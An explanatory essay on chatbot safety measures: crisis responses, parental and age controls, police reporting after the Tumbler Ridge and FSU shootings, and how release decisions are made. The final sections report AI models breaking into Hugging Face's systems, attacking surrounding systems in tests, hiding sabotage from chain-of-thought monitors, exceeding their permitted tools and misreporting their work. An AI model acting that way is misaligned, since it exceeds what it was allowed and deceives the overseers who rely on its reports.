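The first safeguard is how the model itself responds. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to reply with sympathy instead. If someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT should direct them to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. A separate program checks the replies and blocks those that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors and for people who have not logged in. OpenAI acknowledged that this program sometimes let harmful replies through because it rated them as less serious than they were.

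OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the newer model could still have given almost three-quarters as many. The company reported larger gains from an October 2025 update, which it worked on with more than 170 mental health experts.

GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4o in outside tests that autumn. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at recognising mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it gave specific advice for conditions such as depression and eating disorders, instead of a generic suggestion to call a hotline. But Vasan said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Both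 tests came before the safety summaries of 2026, so the evidence that safety in long conversations has improved since then comes mostly from OpenAI's own measurements.

A second safeguard changes which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that software would detect sensitive conversations and pass them to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before replying. By October, OpenAI was moving such conversations to safer models even when the user had started with a different one.

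Routing helps only the people the software recognises as distressed. The sleepless driver, who sounds cheerful, might stay with the original model. A false alarm gives someone a slower and perhaps more guarded answer to an ordinary question. The Stanford and MIT tests compared models, so they give some idea of how well GPT-5 responds to the people who reach it, but not of how often the software fails to route people in distress.

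### Break reminders, parents and trusted contacts

Since summer 2025, ChatGPT has gently reminded users to take a break during long sessions. When OpenAI introduced the reminders, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependence. The reminders don't require any judgement about the user's state of mind, so they are simple to run and hard to get badly wrong. They are also easy to ignore, particularly for somebody who is manic or has no one else to talk to late at night.

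Shorter sessions might not improve people's wellbeing, because heavy use may partly be a symptom of distress. An A/B test could show whether reminders shorten the longest sessions, and a follow-up survey could show whether people then use that time to see friends or sleep. A fall in average session length would not show either of these.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents can limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and get an alert if the system detects that the teenager may be planning self-harm. If the Raines' count of flagged messages is right, such alerts would have given them many chances to learn what was happening. But the controls do nothing for teenagers whose parents never set them up, and a teenager can open another account or use another company's chatbot. An alert can also make matters worse if the teenager is afraid of the parent who receives it.

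OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) calls families' response to the parental controls encouraging but gives no numbers. The most useful figures would be the share of teenage users with a linked parent, the share of real emergencies that led to an alert, and how long each alert took. The outside tests of 2025 examined what the chatbot writes, so they are little help in judging whether a parent would be alerted in time.

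OpenAI introduced a voluntary version for adults in May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name a friend, relative or carer in advance. If software and then a trained reviewer detect a serious concern, OpenAI may notify that person and explain how to help. Human review should remove many of the false alarms that software produces at this scale. But the loneliest users may have nobody to name, and people in a crisis are unlikely to think of setting it up.

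### Working out who is a minor

Stricter rules for teenagers work only if the company knows which users are teenagers. It can ask for a birthday, but a child can make one up. It can also require identification from everyone, but that would give the company a sensitive record of each user. Age prediction is a compromise in which software estimates whether someone is under 18 from their account and how they use it, and users classified as minors get a more restrictive version. OpenAI said in late 2025 that it would introduce age checks that December, along with a more restrictive model for teenagers.

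The errors differ from those in suicide detection because minors are not rare. Suppose that 10% of 1.2 billion weekly users are under 18, and that the software identifies 90% of them while misclassifying 5% of adults as minors. These rates are invented, not OpenAI's. The software would correctly restrict 108 million minors, miss 12 million and wrongly restrict 54 million adults. If the company lowered the threshold so that the software caught 97% of minors but misclassified 15% of adults, it would miss only 3.6 million minors but give 162 million adults the teenage version.

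Adults whom the software mistakes for minors can correct the error by proving their age, though they give up some privacy to do so. A 14-year-old whom it mistakes for an adult has little reason to report it. The company therefore gets many complaints about misclassified adults and very few about missed minors, which over time could push it towards a threshold that is too lenient. To find the missed minors, it needs outside audits with volunteers whose ages the testers know.

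In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, partly over its treatment of children. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states accuse the company of failing to take proper steps to identify children among its users and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The complaints also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. The demand for better age checks is in tension with the complaint about data, since most ways of checking a child's age involve learning more about the child.

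### What these measures cost adults

Many adults want to talk about death without being given a hotline number, including novelists, grieving people, patients with a terminal illness, and people who have had suicidal thoughts for years and already know the hotlines. A chatbot that changes its tone whenever the subject comes up treats them all as incapable. If it becomes too guarded, some will stop confiding in it, including a few who may have nobody else to talk to.

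Some evidence suggests that people value this support. One pilot programme in New York, in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot, reported a decline in loneliness. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told Fortune that a chatbot can't replace the richness of human relationships, "but it's not nothing". The protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o also suggest that people value support from chatbots.

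Participants in the French trial enjoyed conversations that on average left them worse off, which weakens the argument that enjoyment proves benefit. But an average can hide differences between people. A housebound person has fewer dinners with friends to miss, and may gain from an evening chat that would harm a student. This is a good reason for a company to concentrate on signs of danger rather than limit everyone's personal conversations.

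Vasan's praise for GPT-5 also suggests that safer answers can be more useful. Giving an adult a detailed reply about an eating disorder is more respectful than flattering them or offering only a phone number. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences when it added safety summaries to everyday chats, but that result provides little evidence about the rare users whose conversations the summaries are meant to change.

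The privacy objection is harder to answer. To detect a crisis, software has to scan conversations that people believe are private. Safety summaries keep a record of some of their worst moments, and Trusted Contact lets a stranger review what they wrote. Teenagers who know their parents may get an alert could move to a chatbot with no safeguards. A company can reduce these problems by keeping notes for only a short time, limiting who can read them, and telling users plainly when a person might read them.

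Consent matters most when the company wants to involve someone else. An adult who names a trusted contact has agreed beforehand to that person being involved, so the objection that this is paternalistic is much weaker. The objection applies fully when an adult in danger has named nobody and does not want help. In August 2025, OpenAI's policy in self-harm cases was to respect people's privacy by not involving the police, and to keep trying to persuade the person to seek help.

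## When a company should alert the police about a user

OpenAI may alert the police about a user who seems about to hurt somebody else, but it avoids doing so in self-harm cases, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

A laboratory whose chatbot is used only by researchers rarely has to decide whether to alert the police, because a violent message from one of them is probably a test. But if one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users were planning to kill someone, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would be 1,200 people. Some of them would mention their plans to the chatbot, and OpenAI would have those messages on its servers.

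### From an automatic flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can reach the police. OpenAI defines the thresholds in words, not numbers.

| Stage | What OpenAI looks for | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scan | Signals of harmful activity or a broken rule | Human review |
| Human review | A broken rule, or signs that the user may commit violence | Dismissal, a ban or further investigation |
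| Ban | An offence serious enough to end access | Loss of the account and a search for the user's other accounts; the user can appeal |
| In-depth investigation | Indicators of potentially serious harm in the real world | A risk assessment using set criteria |
| Police report | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI notifies the police |

The reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time, because software can easily misclassify a history student's questions about a massacre as a plan for one.

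Banning a user requires less evidence than reporting them to the police. OpenAI can therefore ban someone it considers too dangerous to use ChatGPT and tell no one outside the company. After the ban, it can no longer see what that person does next, unless it recognises them when they open another account.

Many users disliked even this limited reporting. When OpenAI disclosed it in August 2025, Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were incensed to learn that the company scanned their chats and might call the police.

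### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without informing the police.

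OpenAI's software had flagged her account after she described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, the law firm that represents the Raines. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province's government has since alleged, based on what whistleblowers told the Journal, that Altman was among the leaders who overruled the safety team.

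In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not reported the user because its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which it then required before alerting the police. The attack came eight months after the flag, so even a reviewer who foresaw it might have concluded that it was not imminent. Imminence is a sensible test for deciding whether to send police immediately, but it works badly for someone who may spend months preparing.

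The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar out, because she opened a second account. OpenAI found this account only after her name became public, even though it had a system for catching banned users who return.

O'Leary wrote the letter two days after a meeting in Ottawa that ministers called "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. In it, O'Leary said OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible and could now report users who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. OpenAI also promised better detection of returning users and, at the ministers' request, direct contacts with the Canadian police.

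O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI had probably begun it before the attack. The letter does not mention rechecking accounts banned under the old criteria. There would have been few accounts to recheck if OpenAI had looked only at those that were banned for violence and that staff had already debated reporting.

The Canadian ministers thus got promises but no new legal duty. That September, Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said the case showed an urgent need for strong national safeguards (Omid, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*, 2026). The province was suing for damages and for a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

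Sharma also complained that OpenAI would not give the province the chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI's rules on government requests limit disclosure to valid legal process and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). This may explain the refusal, since the emergency was over.

By then OpenAI faced dozens of lawsuits from victims and their families. It first filed motions arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases, because they concern the province's policing, mental health treatment and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It later argued in another motion that it had no legal duty to tell the police. A less redacted version of that motion became public on 7 December, 凤凰网 reports.

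In the same motion, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's requests and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). This is good evidence that the model often answered properly, but a user whose requests ChatGPT refuses that often should be easy to notice. The chatbot also advised her on how to get around its safeguards, according to Mother Jones findings reported in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

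OpenAI says that after several safer answers in autumn 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about the new model, wrote that she would use another AI, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If so, the safer model ended most of the conversations without reducing the danger.

### The Florida State University lawsuit

OpenAI employees had read Van Rootselaar's conversations. A lawsuit in Florida concerns conversations that, according to the plaintiff, OpenAI's systems never flagged.

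On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in May 2026.

In the *Complaint* (2026), Joshi alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months about subjects that together would have led "any thinking human" to suspect an attack. He asked when the student union was busiest, for example, which on its own could be a question from someone who wanted to avoid queues. Joshi argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to recognise the pattern and alert a person, who could have decided whether the police needed to investigate. Joshi separately claims that ChatGPT is a defective product.

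OpenAI argues that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A spokesperson told Claims Journal (2026) that the shooting was a tragedy but that ChatGPT was not responsible for it. The parties also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects the company's conduct, and Joshi argues that it does not, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Separately, the Florida Attorney General says that state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading the chat logs.

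Quite possibly, nobody at OpenAI knew about the plan. Whether a reasonable monitoring system would have found it is harder to say and depends on the full transcripts. If courts hold companies responsible only for what their staff have read, a company can protect itself by reading fewer conversations. OpenAI would then be in more legal trouble over Tumbler Ridge, where its monitoring worked, than over Florida, where it allegedly failed.

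### The duty to warn

People in the United States generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else. For example, a customer who overhears a threat in a bar does not have to report it. The law makes an exception for people who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California applied this exception to psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*.

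In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

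The court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, they might warn the victim, call the police or take some other step. Therapists can't escape the duty by failing to pay attention, because it also covers dangers they should have recognized.

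California later narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found that a county had no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child there. He killed a child there soon after his release. Under a 1985 state law, therapists can be liable for failing to protect someone only if a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

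In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI denies having the special duty of a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The limit to identifiable victims, on which OpenAI relies, makes sense when the duty is to warn the victim, because a therapist can't call everyone in a town. It makes less sense for a report to the police, who can protect a school without knowing which pupils are in danger.

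If courts in British Columbia hear the cases, they may set a different threshold for alerting the police. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist disclose a man's plan to kill sex workers in one Vancouver neighbourhood, although the man had not singled out a victim. But the court did not require psychiatrists to make such disclosures.

### Therapist, telephone company or social network

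People confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists. Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, has written that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a user who described herself as a minor with mental health problems. However, a therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, examines them and knows their name, while OpenAI may have only an email address. Therapists also have professional standards for judging danger, but reviewers of chatbot conversations have nothing comparable, so a court would have to decide what a competent reviewer should have noticed.

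OpenAI scans the messages in its chats, and its own model writes half of them. That makes a telephone company a poor comparison, because it carries conversations between other people and the law sharply restricts when it may listen. OpenAI tried to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed by invoking the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, but Corley found that it had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the act applies, it lets a provider voluntarily give messages to American authorities in an emergency.

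OpenAI operates most like a social network, which also scans what people write, employs reviewers and bans accounts. American law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but has no equivalent general rule for threats of violence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also gives social networks broad immunity for what their users post. Joshi argues that this immunity does not cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI's model creates its own answers.

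Many people may see a threat on a social network, and any of them can report it. But when someone describes a plan only to ChatGPT, OpenAI may be the only other party able to act. That gives the company a strong moral reason to act, whichever comparison a court prefers when deciding its legal duty.

The case for a legal duty to report is strongest once trained staff have read a conversation and judged the user dangerous enough to ban. By then the company knows something specific about one person, much as a therapist does, and reporting it takes little effort. A duty to search for such people among 1.2 billion users would be far more intrusive. But without some minimum standard for monitoring, the narrower duty would apply only to companies that choose to monitor.

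### Missed attacks and false reports

A company can calculate how sure it should be before it reports a user. Suppose that preventing an attack does 1,000 units of good, that the police would prevent one in five of the attacks reported to them, and that a false report does 1 unit of harm. Reporting a real attacker then does 200 units of good on average. If p is the probability that the user is a real attacker, a report does more good than harm when 200p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 0.5%.

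At that threshold, the company would report about 200 harmless people for every attacker. If a false report does 10 units of harm instead, the threshold rises to nearly 5%, or about 20 harmless people per attacker. These values are invented, but across a wide range of plausible values, the company should report people who are probably harmless. "Credible" therefore can't sensibly mean "more likely than not". The harm each false report does is also very important, because the detection software produces so many false alarms.

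Sending the police to a user can cause severe harm. The Washington Post, which recorded fatal police shootings in the United States from 2015 to 2024, found signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed. Officers who arrive expecting a future mass murderer may frighten a person in crisis into behaving dangerously. A malicious partner or flatmate could also get the police sent to an innocent person by typing threats into that person's account.

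People who fear a report may stop seeking help. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have unwanted thoughts about stabbing a relative, be horrified by them and never act on them. People with such thoughts need to be able to tell somebody. Poddar stopped seeing his psychologist after the police questioned him.

Some evidence suggests that this harm is large even for therapists. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had raised homicide rates by about 5%. Patients may have hidden their intentions, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate could be wrong if states that passed such laws differed in other ways, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives. Chatbot users can also leave more easily than patients, because they can download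 a model and run it on their own computers, where no company will see what they write.

Commercial pressure can lead a company to report too few users or too many. Before a disaster, it has a reason to report very few because some users object to surveillance. Lawsuits and angry ministers after a disaster give it a reason to report too many, since a harmless person whom the police visit may never learn who sent them. A company could reduce both errors by having clinicians assess unclear cases, asking for a mental health team where one exists, and reviewing banned users again after a few weeks.

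### What the companies' policies allow

OpenAI describes when it will report a user to the police without being asked. The other large companies' standard terms mostly describe when they may disclose information, which leaves those companies more room to decide case by case.

Google's rules for government requests allow it to give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention, whereas OpenAI has been reluctant to involve the police in suicide cases. Microsoft's privacy statement permits disclosure to help prevent loss of life or serious injury. Neither company's policy explicitly requires the harm to be imminent.

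Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram come closer to a commitment. The company says it works with law enforcement when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. But Meta wrote those rules mainly for posts and messages between people, rather than for private conversations with its chatbot. Anthropic's privacy policy lets it disclose personal data when necessary to protect anyone's health and safety, and xAI reserves a similar right in general terms.

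Users and the police can't tell from these permissions how often a company acts on them. O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would work on being transparent about its reports. The most helpful numbers would be how many users its staff review, ban and report each year, how many of the reports the police consider credible, and how many lead to someone getting hurt.

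## How release decisions are made and how deadlines affect them

Once a model is public, the company can ban dangerous users or report them to the police. Before release, it has to decide whether the model is fit for a billion people to use, often with a launch date already chosen.

### From candidate model to launch

Engineers first pick a release candidate from the model versions that training produced. Capability tests then measure what it can do, including things the company doesn't want the public to use it for, such as breaking into computers. Safety tests check how it responds to harmful requests. Alignment tests check whether it stays within its instructions during ordinary work.

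OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out the company's rules for the most dangerous AI abilities. The current version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each field, a model can reach a High or a Critical level. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

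A high score on a capability test raises the standard that a model's safeguards must meet, and the launch has to wait until they meet it. Alignment tests can be closer to pass-or-fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes one for GPT-6 Astra that could block even internal deployment, in which only the company's staff use the model.

Outside experts may also test the model. A panel of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and advises the company's leaders. The leaders decide whether to release the model, though a board committee can delay a launch. OpenAI publishes the test findings in the system card.

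| Step at OpenAI | Can it stop a launch? | What a fixed date can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of candidate | No | A late candidate shortens every later step |
| Capability tests | Yes, until the safeguards match the level found | Testers have less time to find out what the model can do |
| Safety and alignment tests | Only if OpenAI has made them launch-blocking | Testers find a fault too late to fix it |
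| Outside testing | No, outsiders only report | Outsiders get a few days, or an unfinished version |
| Safety Advisory Group | No, it only recommends | The group has to judge incomplete results |
| Decision by leaders | Yes | The people deciding may have promised the date |
| System card | No | The card comes out after the model |

Suppose a company plans four weeks between choosing a candidate model and launching it, with two weeks for tests, one for fixing faults and one for review. If training finishes ten days late and the launch date stays the same, 18 days remain. The company can still run all 14 days of tests, but it then has only four days, instead of two weeks, to fix any faults, test the changed model again and review the results.

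### Launches that critics called rushed

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to work. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published GPT-4o's system card in August, almost three months after the launch.

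These accounts are compatible. The party invitations show that managers expected the model to pass, but not that they were ready to ignore a failure. Still, a tester who finds a problem after the invitations have gone out has to disappoint many more people than one who finds it earlier.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported that testers often examined earlier versions of a model rather than the released one. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made testing faster and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the released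 ones.

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 a few days later. METR, an outside group that measures what AI systems can do, wrote that it had tested o3 over a relatively short time and that more effort would probably have gotten better performance from the model. METR's results were therefore closer to a minimum estimate of o3's abilities than a full measure.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and let free users try it within days, but did not publish its model card, the company's equivalent of a system card, until mid-April. Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability. "Experimental" is a poor label for a model in a free app with hundreds of millions of users, though it would be reasonable for one that a few developers were trying out.

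OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. The company said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models.

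OpenAI's reasoning makes some sense for weapons and hacking, because if a stronger model has already passed tests for those risks, a weaker one probably adds little danger. The reasoning makes much less sense for consumer harms, because a less capable model can still flatter someone or give a bad answer about suicide. OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month after releasing it to developers.

Around the start of 2026, people on Musk's social network X discovered that xAI's Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to undress them. This was the worst case from that period, and it had little to do with a shortage of testing time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images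 of minors. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

Testing the feature on a few photographs would have revealed this fault within an hour. Either xAI did not run such a test, or it knew about the fault and launched anyway. The second is at least plausible, because xAI had been selling a "spicy" image mode since the previous summer.

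OpenAI's critics in 2026 complained mostly that safeguards and documents the company had promised were missing. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project said OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on the loss of human control. OpenAI did publish a long system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of release, so this complaint is narrower than the one about GPT-4.1.

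### What testing time proves

A longer test period gives people more chances to find a fault they were not looking for. Suppose a team has a 10% chance each week of discovering a particular dangerous ability. The chance that it has found the ability is 10% after one week and about 94% (1 − 0.9²⁶) after 26 weeks. If automation lets the team search ten times as fast, one week of testing equals ten weeks at the old speed, and the chance is about 65%. In this example, a company that cut testing from six months to one week would lower its chance of finding the ability from 94% to 65% if it also adopted the faster tools, and to 10% if it did not.

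The tenfold gain applies only to faults that automated tests are designed to find. These tests can try a million known tricks on a model overnight, but they are less likely to produce the unusual request that a chemist thinks of in the seventh week of testing.

Some harms also take time to appear in people. The trials of chatbots and loneliness lasted 28 days because the researchers wanted to know how a month of conversations affects people. Simulated users can get through a month of conversations in an hour, but they can't show whether those conversations make people lonely. A company that wants this kind of evidence before a launch has to give the model to volunteers for weeks or rely on what it learned from an earlier model.

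The number of days alone is therefore weak evidence. A week of testing could be ample for a small update to a model that testers know well, and six months could be too little for a model with a new kind of ability. The Financial Times report is worrying mainly because it described short access alongside other weaknesses, especially the testing of unfinished versions. OpenAI said these versions were basically identical to the final models, but its assurance is less comforting because that same month it released an update that changed ChatGPT's manner toward users in a way the company hadn't expected.

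### How safety frameworks treat rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI previously would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The revised framework allowed it to release a high-risk model once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would instead ban the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and for people who know little about AI. A safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to measure before release. Both have a point, but the change left the public,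 rather than testers, to discover problems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for also dropping its framework's requirement to test fine-tuned versions.

OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) lists four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, and say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

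The clause has a sensible rationale, because criminals who can already get help with computer viruses from a rival's poorly guarded model gain little from a second model that is somewhat better guarded. But the second model may also reach people who would never have looked for the first. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would misuse such help when it was already on their phone, that would be 12,000 people. OpenAI does its own counting, and its third condition covers this danger only if it counts these people honestly.

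Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, told Goldman and Kahn that a "race to the bottom" was speeding up. The public notice is the best protection against that. Without such a clause, a company could lower its standards quietly, but a company that announces the change will have to explain itself to customers and regulators.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes a related reservation, that whether the company adopts the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic began with a much firmer rule, promising from 2023 to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safety measures, whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, a change that Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* describes as dialling back the language.

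Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that tests of dangerous abilities often gave ambiguous results, that governments had been slow to act, and that it could not meet some of its planned security standards alone. In place of the promise, it committed to publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. It would still delay development if it believed that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

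These are real reasons, and a promise that a company is going to break does little good. But the old rule was valuable because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company. Under the new one, two companies that are about equally advanced could each decide that it isn't clearly in the lead, and neither would have to pause.

### The slowdown over GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, a capability test delayed a major OpenAI product. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

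An accident had already forced part of the slowdown. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run for longer. It also expanded its monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, its next model down. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false.

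OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this by describing it as giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, because much of a company's computing isn't monitored. The added cost is still large, and no customer asked for the monitoring.

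By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. In tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless considered the new safeguards sufficient for release. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, measured whether the models would attack the systems around them instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, and Astra attempted none.

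OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and it planned to widen access for defenders later. The release was staged, like GPT-2's, except that the public got the rest of the model immediately.

The safety overview also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When researchers told it to hide poor performance or sabotage, it could sometimes do so undetected. OpenAI released it anyway, reasoning that the model misbehaved less often when nobody was pushing it to. The inclusion of this finding makes the rest of the document more credible, because a company that wanted only to reassure people would have left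 it out.

Commercial pressure in August favoured speed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had the competitor clause but did not invoke it. However, a second break-in could have cost OpenAI more than a month's delay would, so the slowdown is also consistent with ordinary business caution.

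### GPT-6.1 Astra and the models that followed

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex that October, but on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, by then its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays an interview Jain gave to The Wall Street Journal, which described two main faults in the model. First, it did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough, and it used outside tools and services for things beyond its task without asking permission. Second, it deceived people more, misreporting what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent at finishing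 tasks. Customers want persistence in an agent, but it also leads agents to bypass restrictions.

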